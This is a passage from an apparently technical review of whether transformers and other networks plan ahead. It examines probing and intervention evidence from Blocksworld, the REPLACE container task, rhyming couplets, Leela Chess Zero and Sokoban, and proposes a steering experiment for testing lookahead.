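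score(k) = M(i, k) + V(t, k),

where i is the current arrangement and t is the target. The first table, M, records adjacency: its entry is high if k came directly after i on some training path. The second, V, records observed reachability: its entry is high if k appeared on a training path that ended at t. The resulting probabilities favour a candidate that is both one move away and on a known route to the target.

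Ordinary training is enough to produce these tables. Each time i occurs in a training path, the update raises the entry for the arrangement that came next and lowers the entries for the others. If k never follows i, M(i, k) keeps falling. The same reasoning applies to V. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer, and the tables they recovered from the full transformer's weights closely matched the graph.

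Blocksworld is an odd test of the reachability table, because every arrangement can be reached from every other. The training paths never revisit an arrangement, which rules out 24 of the 73 as intermediate stops. These are presumably the 24 single towers, since a tower has only one neighbour (the top block must go to the table) and a path that enters one can't leave without going back. If the table held only yes-or-no entries, the model would move at random among the other 49 until it reached the target. But the entries are graded, and training fits them to how often each arrangement came up on the way to the target, so they are probably higher for arrangements close to it. Any valid path counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

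The second table can also make later moves predictable. In the worked instance, the target has red on green on blue, with yellow alone. Three arrangements are one move away from it, and one of these is a tower whose only move leads back to the target. Any path with at least one intermediate stop must therefore reach the target from one of the other two: green on blue with red and yellow alone, or green on blue with red on yellow. Both should have high entries in the target's row of V. A probe given only the target could predict the last stop at least half the time by choosing the more common of the two. Nobody seems to have trained such a probe, but the graph guarantees this result, even though the model would only be adding two rows of numbers to compute its next step.

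Men and colleagues' models can't use this mechanism, because they are language models that read about the arrangements in words instead of having a token for each. But Wang and colleagues show that a network can reliably choose the next move, and its later moves can be predictable, even if it does no lookahead.

On artificial graphs, transformers with up to six layers did much worse when reaching the target required joining pieces of different training paths. A system that worked through successive steps could join them, but their model's reachability table contains only routes that occurred in training. The Blocksworld test had no start-target pairs that required this, so it couldn't reveal the weakness. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that training a model to predict two tokens ahead lets it learn some correct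 routes that no training path contained.

### A transformer that leaves the planning to a planner

In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) built transformers that classify actions as legal or illegal but don't choose moves. STRIPS is the standard notation for describing an action by its preconditions, add list and delete list. Their STRIPS Transformer, introduced in September 2025, learns from random sequences of actions, each labeled legal or illegal. The training data doesn't include the arrangements of blocks between actions.

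The network has one attention head for each statement about the blocks. To judge action i, the head for statement p looks for the most recent earlier action that changed p. If p is a precondition of action i and that earlier action made p false, action i is illegal. Let S(i, j) be close to 1 when action i requires p and action j changes it. The attention that action i pays to action j is then

S(i, j) × ∏ (1 − S(i, k)), with the product over every k between j and i.

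Any later action that also changed p brings the product close to zero, so only the most recent change to p affects the result. In Blocksworld this gives the same answer as counting additions and deletions, because the two alternate.

Each head's weights form a table of which actions require, change or delete its statement. Rounding the entries to 0 or 1 gives a set of planning rules, which Núñez-Molina and colleagues gave to Mimir, a conventional planner. When training used a fixed list of 50 or 100 initial states, Mimir solved on average between 91% and 98% of puzzles with the rules learned in three training runs. When the initial states could vary freely, the averages fell to 65% with five blocks and 53% with eight, mainly because some runs trained badly. The runs with the best training accuracy reached 100% and 94%, respectively.

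A revised version of the paper adds a more ordinary transformer that keeps the special form of attention but has no head reserved for each statement. The rules extracted from it let Mimir solve every Blocksworld puzzle. To extract them, Núñez-Molina and colleagues used artificial "test" actions, each with a single statement as its precondition. If the model classifies the test action for clear(blue) as legal, it is treating blue as clear. These test actions serve the same purpose as a state probe but need no separate classifier, so the answer must have been worked out by the model itself.

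Standard transformers did worse on long sequences. After training on eight-block sequences of up to 50 actions, two versions judged 24% and 36% of sequences of up to 200 actions entirely correctly, against 99.8% for the one with special attention. A single error fails the whole sequence, so a model that judged 99% of individual actions correctly would get a 150-action sequence fully right only about 22% of the time. Still, the result fits poorly with Sarrof and colleagues' prediction that the ability to check such plans should carry over to longer ones, perhaps because real training differs from the idealised training behind the prediction. The standard transformers had nevertheless learned the rules of Blocksworld correctly, since rules extracted from them on short sequences let Mimir solve every puzzle.

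The plans for eight blocks averaged about 27 actions, and Mimir did all the searching. The training sequences contained no information about a goal until the end, so the transformers' activations before that point can't depend on one. Anything a probe found in those activations about block positions or legal moves would be state tracking without lookahead towards a goal.

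## Does the model represent the goal and subgoals, or only copy the goal text?

A Blocksworld prompt describes the goal state in full, so a probe that finds the goal in a model's activations may only be detecting a copy of the text. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) provides better evidence from a different planning task, which involves containers and objects. In that task, the hidden state from which a model generates its next action contained little of the goal description but did contain what the model had to do next. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a probe for unstated subgoals in Blocksworld.

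### Retained, compared or derived

"The model represents the goal" can mean at least three things. In the worked instance, red starts on blue and green starts on yellow. The goal is to have red on green, green on blue, and yellow alone.

The weakest claim is that the model retains the goal text, for example that green belongs on blue. A stronger claim is that it computes how the current state still differs from the goal, for example that red and green are misplaced while blue and yellow are already in place. The strongest claim is that it computes an unstated subgoal, such as "blue must be clear".

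The subgoal clear(blue) is missing from the prompt and from any list of differences between the start and goal arrangements. Red is on blue at the start and green is on blue in the goal, so clear(blue) is false in both, but it has to be true in between. To find this subgoal, the model has to reason backwards from the goal through the rules. Only stack(green, blue) can put green on blue, and that action requires blue to be clear.

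A linear probe can do some of the comparison between the goal and the current state itself. Let G be 1 if the goal has green on blue and C be 1 if the current state does. The requirement is unmet exactly when G − C > ½. Since G − C is a weighted sum, a probe could detect the unmet requirement from a copied goal and a tracked state, even if the model never compared them. "Green is misplaced" is a better label for probing the remaining difference between the state and the goal. It depends on whether the block now under green matches the one that should be there, and a weighted sum of separate facts can't reliably make that comparison.

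### Three ways to simplify a state

Li and colleagues use the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning to describe what a model keeps and discards. A state abstraction maps each state to a simpler one, so that several states become the same. The three abstractions they study differ in what must match before two states, s₁ and s₂, can merge.

| What the abstraction preserves | Their name for it | s₁ and s₂ can merge only if |
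|---|---|---|
| The world's dynamics | world-irrelevant | every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities |
| The value of each action | Q\*-irrelevant | Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a |
| Only the best action | π\*-irrelevant | π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂) |

Q\*(s, a) is the highest total reward available after taking action a in state s, and π\*(s) is the best action in s. A model that preserved the dynamics could predict the result of any sequence of actions. A model that preserved only Q\* could rank the actions but couldn't predict the states they lead to, and one that preserved only π\* could still solve every problem perfectly.

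### A task with containers and objects

In their REPLACE task, an agent stands in front of one of several containers in a row. It can step left or right, take an object from the nearby container or put one there, and carry several objects at once. The prompt describes the initial and desired situations and sometimes lists actions already taken. Objects missing from the desired situation must end up in the agent's hands. A second version replaces the row with a grid of six rooms.

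In one example, the agent has just moved to a basket that holds a creature and a letter. The desired situation has only the creature there, so the agent must take the letter, which is the correct "next object". It must then take a key from the container to the left and move a beer from the first container on the right to the second. The correct subgoals are 0, −1, +1 and +2, the positions of the containers to visit relative to the agent.

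Li and colleagues trained probes for ten such properties. The current and goal contents of the containers relate to the dynamics, while the subgoals and the objects within reach relate to the value of each action. The next object and its direction are enough to determine the best action.

The models tested were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3, all from 2023 and 2024. Some were fine-tuned on 10,000 solved examples, and others were given only two examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning greatly improved performance in the row version, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached the goal 88% of the time with fine-tuning and 3% of the time with only the prompt examples.

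The probes had two layers and read the last hidden state before the model's answer. Because the properties have different numbers of possible values, Li and colleagues converted each score x to a recovery rate,

max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β),

where β is the score from guessing labels according to how common they are. A rate of 0% is no better than such guessing, and 100% is perfect.

### What the probes recovered

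For the fine-tuned Llama 3 in the row version, the average recovery rates by abstraction were 30.6% for the dynamics, 73.0% for the values and 87.8% for the best action. The dynamics average drops to about 14% without the agent's own position, which the probe recovered almost perfectly. The table gives recovery rates for individual properties in two other models.

| Property | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Llama 2 13B, examples only | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B, examples only |
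|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of containers now | 7.8 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Contents required by the goal | 10.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Objects to hold at the end | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Agent's position | 97.5 | 16.8 | 98.9 | 59.0 |
| Objects within reach | 90.9 | 44.0 | 95.4 | 54.4 |
| Subgoals | 58.7 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 9.6 |
| Next object | 79.6 | 11.6 | 83.1 | 32.5 |
| Direction of next object | 91.7 | 17.5 | 92.0 | 46.3 |

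Li and colleagues conclude that models that perform reasonably well keep goal-relevant information and drop most of the rest, but this conclusion applies to one position in the text. When they gave the probe only the hidden states where the prompt mentions an object, it recovered the object's current and required containers about 95% of the time. The goal text is therefore still in the network, at the words that state it.

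This separation by position is useful evidence against mere copying. A probe that found the next object by comparing a copied goal with a copied current state would need both in the last hidden state, where the container probes recovered only about a tenth of either. Those probes were counted correct only if they got a container's whole contents right, so the last hidden state may also hold partial information. Models prompted with only two examples are a further control. They were given the same puzzles, but the probe recovered almost no subgoals from them, so it was evidently not computing the subgoals from what any language model retains of the text.

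The high score for objects within reach is less convincing. For that property, the probe also received the hidden states at the object's mentions, which contain the object's location. The last hidden state contains the agent's location, so the probe could match the two locations itself even if the model had not.

Decoding the next object is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the next action grabs or puts down that object, so a competent model is about to write its name. Decoding it shows that the model has computed part of the remaining difference between the current state and the goal, as a greedy model must, but not whether it represents later steps.

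Only the subgoal probes test further ahead, because their targets include containers to visit later. Their success doesn't depend much on the probe's extra layer, since the rate for Llama 2 fell only from 59% to 55% with a single layer. But Li and colleagues report one figure for all the subgoals together. The first subgoal largely determines the next action, so the probe may recover the later ones much less than 59% of the time. The probe could also get most of the answer, except the order of the visits, if the model represented only which containers still have the wrong contents.

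In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed only what mattered to the task. In the original version, the colours of objects make no difference. In the new version, the goal specifies colours, and the agent can paint an object, but only in a colour it doesn't already have. After fine-tuning on this version, the probe recovered which colours a nearby object did not have at 38%, up from zero in a model trained on the original. Recovery of its actual colour stayed at 2%. The model had apparently computed which colours it could legally paint the object, but the last hidden state did not hold the object's current colour, from which it computed them.

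They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on sequences with random legal moves mixed in, but the recovery rate for the dynamics fell from 30.6% to 27.4%. Emami and colleagues report that random-walk training improves recovery of the Blocksworld world model. That improvement appeared in the model's output probabilities and not in the validity probes, so the two studies may seem to conflict only because they measured different things.

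### The same abstractions in Blocksworld

To preserve the dynamics of Blocksworld, a model would have to keep the complete current arrangement of blocks and the complete goal. It could drop little besides the order in which the prompt lists the piles.

Preserving the values requires much less information. Suppose each action counts as 1 and the model is about to fill the first blank of the worked instance. It needs six actions in total if it lifts red and eight if it lifts green, and lifting blue or yellow breaks the rules. The value abstraction keeps those facts and merges all puzzles that share them. The best-action abstraction keeps only the fact that red is the best block to lift.

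"Blue must be clear" isn't among these facts. It explains why red is the better choice, but a model could store the 6 and the 8, or just the answer "red", without representing the reason. Li and colleagues count subgoals as part of the value abstraction because in REPLACE the list of containers to visit makes the values convenient to calculate. So evidence that a Blocksworld model preserves the values wouldn't show whether it represents subgoals.

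Li and colleagues also say that the abstractions being compared must differ in the chosen task, or probing can't show which one the model represents. Their example is Othello, where the legal moves reveal most of the board, so a successful board probe might mean only that the model represents which moves are legal.

Four-block puzzles easily meet the condition for the best action, with 5,329 pairs of current arrangement and goal but only 16 possible moves. The full arrangement and the set of legal actions are harder to separate. An unstack action names both the block it lifts and the one underneath, so when the hand is empty, the legal actions reveal the top two blocks of every pile. By a count made for this comparison, that is enough to reconstruct all 13 arrangements of three blocks, 49 of the 73 for four blocks, and 141 of the 501 for five. The fill-in-the-blank format used by Men and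 colleagues has much less of this problem, since "pick-up red" doesn't name the block underneath.

### Sub-tasks that the prompt lists

A model may not need to keep representing the goal if it can look it up again in the prompt. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an open 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each of the 253 prompts listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and the model wrote code for them in order.

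They found 122 attention heads (units that carry information between positions) whose combined output encoded the sub-task the model was about to start. To decode it, they inserted that output into a second run of the same model and asked which operation was being performed. The model's answer matched the upcoming code about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time at the indentation of the new line, three tokens before the code for the sub-task began. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones.

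Because the prompt lists the sub-tasks in order, the model only has to find the first one it hasn't finished. Its success is evidence that it computes the remaining difference, but it didn't have to derive any subgoals. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently rereads the task description, compares it with the progress in the text so far and works on what remains. This fits the REPLACE results well, where the goal stays represented at the words that state it and the last position represents what to do next. If Blocksworld models work the same way, failing to find the goal with a probe at some step isn't evidence that the model has lost track of it.

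A model may represent a goal only approximately, even when the goal stays visible in the prompt. In the grid-navigation study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the prompt showed the whole grid, including the goal square. A nonlinear probe placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but it found the exact square less often in larger grids.

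### A goal that the model never sees

A model can't copy the goal if its input doesn't include it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained six-layer transformers to predict the moves of agents on a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured squares. Each agent had to visit certain colours in a fixed order. The input included the grid and the moves, but not the reward, task description or goal.

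A subgoal here is a pair of colours that the agent visits one after the other. There are four such pairs, and each training task joins three of them. Linear probes predicted the agent's current subgoal from the model's activations at every step. Their accuracy, averaged over ten trained models, jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly midway through the network. The probe also gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent's moves revealed more about where it was heading.

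Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the middle layers clearly make the hidden subgoal easier to decode. But the published list of training tasks shows that the agent's past moves reveal a lot about the subgoal. Each colour belongs to only one pair, so once an agent has reached the first colour of a pair, its subgoal is certain. After it completes a pair, only two of the four possible subgoals can come next in any training task, and they are equally common. An observer who remembered only the last coloured square would be right 25% of the time before the agent reached any colour, 50% of the time between pairs and 100% of the time within a pair. If all parts of the journey take about equally long and the probing data follow the same list, the observer would be right 71% of the time overall.

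The probes did worse than this simple rule. The experiment therefore shows that a model can represent a subgoal that nobody gave it, but this representation may be little more than a partial record of which square the agent visited last. Even when the goal is hidden, the model can still infer it from past behaviour.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a small controller for each subgoal, which changes the activations at one layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. They then switched the controllers on in the right order for a new task. It had twelve colours, twice as many as in training, and every step from one pair to the next was new. The models often completed the task, and did best with the controller near the middle of the network. But the controllers learned from labelled subgoals, so they may add information that the model doesn't work out on its own.

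### What a Blocksworld subgoal probe would need

The most obvious label marks each block that must be uncovered. A block y would count if it is covered both now and in the goal, but every successful plan has to clear it in between. A conventional planner can check this by searching for a plan that never clears y. More simply, y must be uncovered exactly when the block on top of it is misplaced, because misplaced blocks have to move and the others can stay where they are.

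The shortcut makes the labels easy to compute but limits the conclusions they support. A greedy model that tracks the current state and lists the misplaced blocks already has all the information in the labels, so a probe could perfectly decode "blue must be clear" from such a model.

The order in which blocks must be uncovered is a more demanding label. Suppose red is on blue, and green is on yellow on orange. The goal is red on orange, and yellow on green on blue. Red can't move to orange, nor green to blue, because both destinations are covered. Neither block is covering its own destination, so the greedy rule that solved the worked instance gives no answer here. The only optimal plan moves red to the table, green to blue, yellow to green and red to orange. Starting with green takes one more move.

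| Possible label before the first move | Correct answer | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| What the goal puts on blue | green | a copy of the prompt |
| Misplaced blocks | red, green, yellow | the comparison that greedy choice needs |
| Blocks to uncover that the goal leaves covered | blue, orange | the misplaced blocks and the current state |
| Which of these to uncover first | blue | counting the blocks on top of each |
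| Block that makes a detour | red | the same count |

The number of blocks on top of each target could still explain the last two labels, since one block covers blue and two cover orange. A baseline would need to include those counts and the list of misplaced blocks, and the test would need puzzles in which the target with fewer blocks on top is the wrong one to uncover first.

A complete intermediate arrangement is another possible label. In *System-1.x* (2024), one model divides a Blocksworld puzzle into parts by writing out such an arrangement as a subgoal. In the paper's printed example, every optimal plan passes through the chosen arrangement after two of its five moves. But every statement about the blocks in that arrangement is also true in either the start or the goal, so a probe could assemble it from copied pieces of the two. Scoring only statements that are false in both, such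 as clear(blue) in the worked instance, would be safer.

A puzzle can be labelled if all its optimal plans agree on the subgoal, even if it has more than one such plan. That would bring back many of the puzzles with ties that Men and colleagues excluded. The test also needs covered blocks that can stay covered, because a model may respond to things that merely resemble subgoals. In the grid-navigation study, the model always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path, but it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs without a door. That experiment observed only behaviour and didn't probe for the key as a subgoal.

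A single probe that receives a block's name as an extra input could learn from every block in every puzzle, which would avoid the shortage of positive examples that weakened the state probes of Emami and colleagues. The name should be given as a plain word vector, because a hidden state taken from the block's mention in the prompt could also encode the block's position, as happened with the objects within reach in REPLACE.

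## Does the model use what the probe reads?

No published experiment shows that a transformer solving Blocksworld uses the later moves that a probe can predict from its activations. Men and colleagues tried to show this by hiding earlier moves from the model, but a greedy model that keeps track of the blocks would respond the same way. Researchers have run stricter tests on models that write rhyming verse or play chess or the box-pushing game Sokoban. Changing the information a probe finds changes the move in the game-playing networks, but in several language models that information has no measurable effect on the output.

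A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. A later layer responds only to certain weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, but a probe can use any weighted sum that fits its labels. Training also does little to remove harmless information. In Blocksworld, a probe might predict from the activations that the yellow block moves last only because the model has listed the misplaced blocks, even if nothing about yellow affects the model's choice of first move.

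To test for lookahead, an intervention has to change what the model represents about a later move and show whether its present move changes.

### Where the present answer forms

Before intervening, Men and colleagues measured where in the network the answer to the current blank appears. They applied the matrix E, which normally scores tokens from the final hidden state alone, to vectors from every layer ℓ at the last position N, just before the blank, and compared the top-scoring token with the model's final choice:

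ê = argmax(E h_N^ℓ), e* = argmax(p_N^L).

The extraction rate is how often ê and e* match. It was calculated separately for the attention output, the feed-forward network output, and the whole hidden state.

The attention output had a higher extraction rate than the small network's output, and in the middle layers it often already pointed to the model's answer. This suggests that attention brings the colour to the blank from elsewhere in the text.

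The extraction rate can't distinguish a greedy model from one with lookahead, because both have to retrieve a colour from the text. The rate is mainly useful here for finding the last layers at which later moves could influence the answer, which settles in the whole hidden state between about the 15th and 20th layers.

### Which parts of the text matter

The next measurement estimates which parts of the prompt attention draws on. For each pair of positions, Men and colleagues multiplied the attention weight A by the gradient of the model's error L with respect to that weight, and summed over the attention heads:

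I = |Σ A · ∂L/∂A|.

The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the attention weight, so the product of the two roughly estimates how much the error would change if the model stopped attending to that position. The scores were then averaged over each stretch of text.

The goal text scored highly at all six steps. Recent moves also scored highly. At step 5, the text of steps 3 and 4 mattered more than that of steps 1 and 2. A greedy model needs exactly these sources because it compares the current arrangement, which the latest move has just changed, with the goal.

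The score also doesn't show whether attending to a stretch of text raised or lowered the error, because it takes the absolute value. It counts only attention from the last position, so if the tokens of step 4 already contained information from the initial state, the score would attribute the effect of that information to step 4.

### Hiding the earlier moves

For their causal test, Men and colleagues hid the model's earlier answers. Attention decides how much weight to give a position by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector, called a key, from the other one. They set the keys of all colour words in earlier steps to zero in every layer and recorded the probability y′ of the correct answer at step t. They then restored the keys for one earlier step i, recorded the new probability y″, and calculated

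impact = y″ − y′.

In Vicuna, restoring step 2 alone raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. Restoring step 3 raised the probability of the correct fifth answer by 0.46. The paper argues that a greedy model's earlier steps would contain nothing to help with later decisions, and that the result therefore "causally proves the conclusion of look-ahead planning".

The argument fails because the model can also use an earlier move to work out where the blocks are now. Suppose red starts on blue and green on yellow, as in the worked instance, but the goal is green on red and yellow on blue. The only optimal plan moves red to the table, green onto red, and then yellow onto blue, so the answers are red, table, green, red, yellow, blue.

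A greedy model puts the block in the hand in its final place if that place is free, and on the table otherwise. At step 6 the hand is holding yellow, which belongs on blue. If the earlier moves are hidden, the model can use only the initial arrangement to determine whether blue is free. Red covers blue in that arrangement, so the model answers "table". If step 2 is visible, the model can also use the fact that red moved to the table and left blue free, so it answers "blue". Restoring step 2 therefore raises the probability of the correct answer from 0 to 1, even though this model does no lookahead.

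The larger effect of step 3 on step 5 also fits state tracking. In this puzzle, step 3 lifts green off yellow, and step 5 lifts yellow. Without access to step 3, the model has no information showing that yellow is free to move. Since one move in the test puzzles often uncovers the next block to be moved, recent moves should have the largest effect even in a greedy model. Men and colleagues instead take the importance of recent steps as a sign that the model's lookahead is still weak.

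Another problem is that the test measures how earlier moves affect later answers, whereas lookahead, as defined here, requires information about later moves to affect an earlier answer. The test could in principle detect pre-caching, in which the model works out something at step 2 that it will need at step 6. But hiding step 2 removes both the record of the move and anything the model prepared there, so the 0.24 could come from losing either.

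Researchers could test whether the model needs only a record of its first move, or also preparation for later moves, by using two puzzles with the same start and first move but different goals. They would take the activations at step 2 from one puzzle and insert them into the other. Both sets of activations record the same move, but any preparation in the inserted ones would suit the wrong goal. If the inserted activations helped with the sixth answer as much as the original ones, the model would only have needed the record.

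The masking is also incomplete. A key of zero gives an attention score of zero, which softmax turns into a positive weight (e⁰ = 1 before division by the sum), so the model can still take in some information from the hidden words. Blocking attention completely would require a score of minus infinity.

### Rhymes that a probe finds and the model ignores

Activation patching is a more specific intervention. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the second run's output shifts towards the correct answer for the first prompt. If it does, the hidden state carried information that the model uses.

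In the ICML workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) combined patching with linear probes on rhyming couplets. For example, the prompt gives a first line ending in "fright", and the model writes a second line ending in "night". They tested whether the hidden state at the line break already held information about the coming rhyme, using models of several sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

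In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme word at the end of the new line much better from the line break than from the line's first word. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based on word frequencies, so the models do not encode such information for all text.

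Ma and Rui then patched in hidden states from prompts whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme when they replaced the hidden states of every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the end word of line 1 | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
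| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where patching a single layer changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). The other models used the end word directly when generating the rhyme. Inserting zeros or hidden states from an unrelated sentence at the end word almost never produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

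Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may passively collect information by attending to the end word, without any later computation using it. The same could be true of the hidden states that Men and colleagues probed at step 1. A probe could score high there even if the model works out each later move afresh from the goal text when it reaches the blank.

The positive result in Gemma-3-27B is also limited evidence of planning, because the patched hidden state might carry only the sound the second line must end with, which the prompt already fixes, rather than a word the model has chosen. The Blocksworld equivalent would be a hidden state that only copies the goal. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts.

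### When the intervention fails

An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the model lacks a plan. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six standard methods of changing the rhyme that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, would write. None made the intended word the model's top prediction. One method, activation patching, greatly reduced the score of the natural answer but didn't produce the intended one.

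A seventh method worked. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and strengthened one for "around". In one example, the probability of "around" rose from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.457.

Jacopin concludes that six methods can't detect rhyme planning after holding them to a stricter test than the transcoder method. The six had to change the top prediction, whereas the transcoder method only had to raise a probability. They also added the new rhyme without suppressing the old one, which Jacopin identifies as a reason they failed. Even the transcoder method reached a probability of 0.1 in only 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme.

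The successful edit also may not be evidence of lookahead, because it was made at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. Strengthening a feature for "around" there may only make "around" more likely as the next word. A July 2026 revision adds that the same edit at the line break had no effect.

The six failures therefore show mainly that the choice of method, position and measure of success can hide an effect. They don't directly show that probes miss plans, because all six methods were meant to change the output, not to read information from the activations. A failed probe is still only weak evidence that a plan is absent, because its result also depends on the probe's type and position.

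### A later chess move that affects the present one

Jenner and colleagues tested how later moves influence an earlier one in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. They studied the network that chooses its moves, without the program's usual search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

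*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* makes a small change to each chess position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affects Leela's choice of move but hardly affects a weaker network's. The change is meant to target whatever Leela computes beyond simple rules of thumb. The paper then patches Leela's activations on the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

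When the best line consists of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, patching the landing square of that next move at the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any unrelated square averaged 0.55. One attention head carries information from the landing square of the next move to the landing square of the current move. Setting a single attention weight in that head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

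Here information does flow from a later move to an earlier choice, as lookahead requires. But patching and zeroing only disrupt that information. Jenner and colleagues didn't insert a different future move into the network and check whether its current move changed to match. They also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

Even when a network uses its representation of later moves, that representation may not determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but the network output a different one. Probes still predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching that move's landing square still affected the correct move's score. But the final layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing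 moves with safer ones. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Something similar might explain some of the Blocksworld puzzles that Llama and Vicuna failed. A model that gave a wrong answer could still have computed the right later moves.

### Writing a new route into a Sokoban player

The closest precedent for a Blocksworld experiment comes from Sokoban, a game in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that was a recurrent network, which repeatedly updates the same internal state, rather than a transformer. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which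 the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. These probes did much better than linear probes given only the board.

Bush and colleagues then took the probe's weight vector w_k for an answer k and added it to the activations g of individual squares:

g′ = g + w_k.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent completed the level by the long route when they edited the network's third layer.

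| Route edited | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The "never" edits might have worked partly by making the short route look blocked, as a wall would. But the direction edit covered only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. In the examples shown, the probes also read out the long route after the edit. This is good evidence that the network uses what the probes read, though the comparison with random vectors is less precise for the agent's path because their success there varied so much.

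*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) explains how a Sokoban network can build such a plan. Parts of the network's internal state record which way a box at each location will be pushed. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Nobody has described a comparable mechanism in a transformer that solves Blocksworld.

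### Editing a later move in Blocksworld

A comparable Blocksworld experiment would change which block the model represents as moving second and test whether the model then chooses a different block to move first. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. It could use the tied puzzle described earlier, in which red starts on blue, green starts on yellow, and the goal is to swap red and green.

| | First move | Second move | Third move |
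|---|---|---|---|
| Plan starting with red | red to table | green to blue | red to yellow |
| Plan starting with green | green to table | red to yellow | green to blue |

The training data should contain both plans equally often for puzzles like this, so that the model doesn't learn a fixed way to break ties. The model should then give "red" and "green" similar probabilities at the first blank.

The edit shifts the activations toward those of a model that will lift red second and away from those of a model that will lift green second. The vectors for this edit shouldn't come from an ordinary future-move probe. An optimal plan never lifts the same block twice in a row, so such a probe could predict that red is second partly from evidence that red is not first. Adding its vector might then only make the model less likely to give "red" as its first answer.

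The matched puzzles proposed earlier as a control avoid much of this problem, because the first move stays the same while the second varies. From sets in which neither red nor green moves first, researchers could take the average hidden state when red comes second and subtract the average when another block does. Call the result v_red, and calculate v_green in the same way. The edit just before the first blank is then

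h′ = h + α(v_red − v_green),

where α sets its strength. It should go into a layer below the 15th, before the model's answer settles.

| What the model does | Effect of the edit on the first answer |
|---|---|
| Uses later moves to choose the first | "green" becomes more likely |
| Computes later moves but doesn't use them yet | little or no change |
| Tracks the blocks and chooses greedily | little or no change |
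| Treats the added vector as a cue for the word "red" | "red" becomes more likely |

The prediction for lookahead is distinctive because pushing the model towards "red" as a later answer should make it write "green" now. It should then write the rest of the plan that starts with "green". Random vectors of the same size shouldn't have this effect, and probes for the current state and the goal should give the same readings before and after the edit.

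A null result would mean little if the method could not change the model's choice at all. The researchers should therefore also edit the model's representation of a block's position, which even a greedy model needs, and confirm that the first answer changes.

A positive result would still need one more check, because the model might keep only a ranking of which blocks to move. Pushing red into second place would then move green to first without the model calculating where the moves lead. The plan that starts with green also ends with green, so if the edit had changed the plan, a separate probe should now predict green as the last block lifted. A ranking that lists each block once wouldn't explain that prediction.

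## Does the answer change when a model writes out its reasoning first?

Written reasoning makes a probe score harder to interpret. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. That text can include moves that the model tries and then replaces when they fail. By the time the model starts its final plan, it has usually already written the later moves, so a probe that predicts them may only be detecting a copy from that text. A copied goal raised the same problem, but here the text contains the plan itself.

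Suppose the model writes "green has to go on blue, so red must come off first" before its plan in the worked instance. At the first blank, it can use attention to copy "green" from that sentence. Even a perfect probe score for the second move wouldn't show that the model had computed anything beyond what it wrote.

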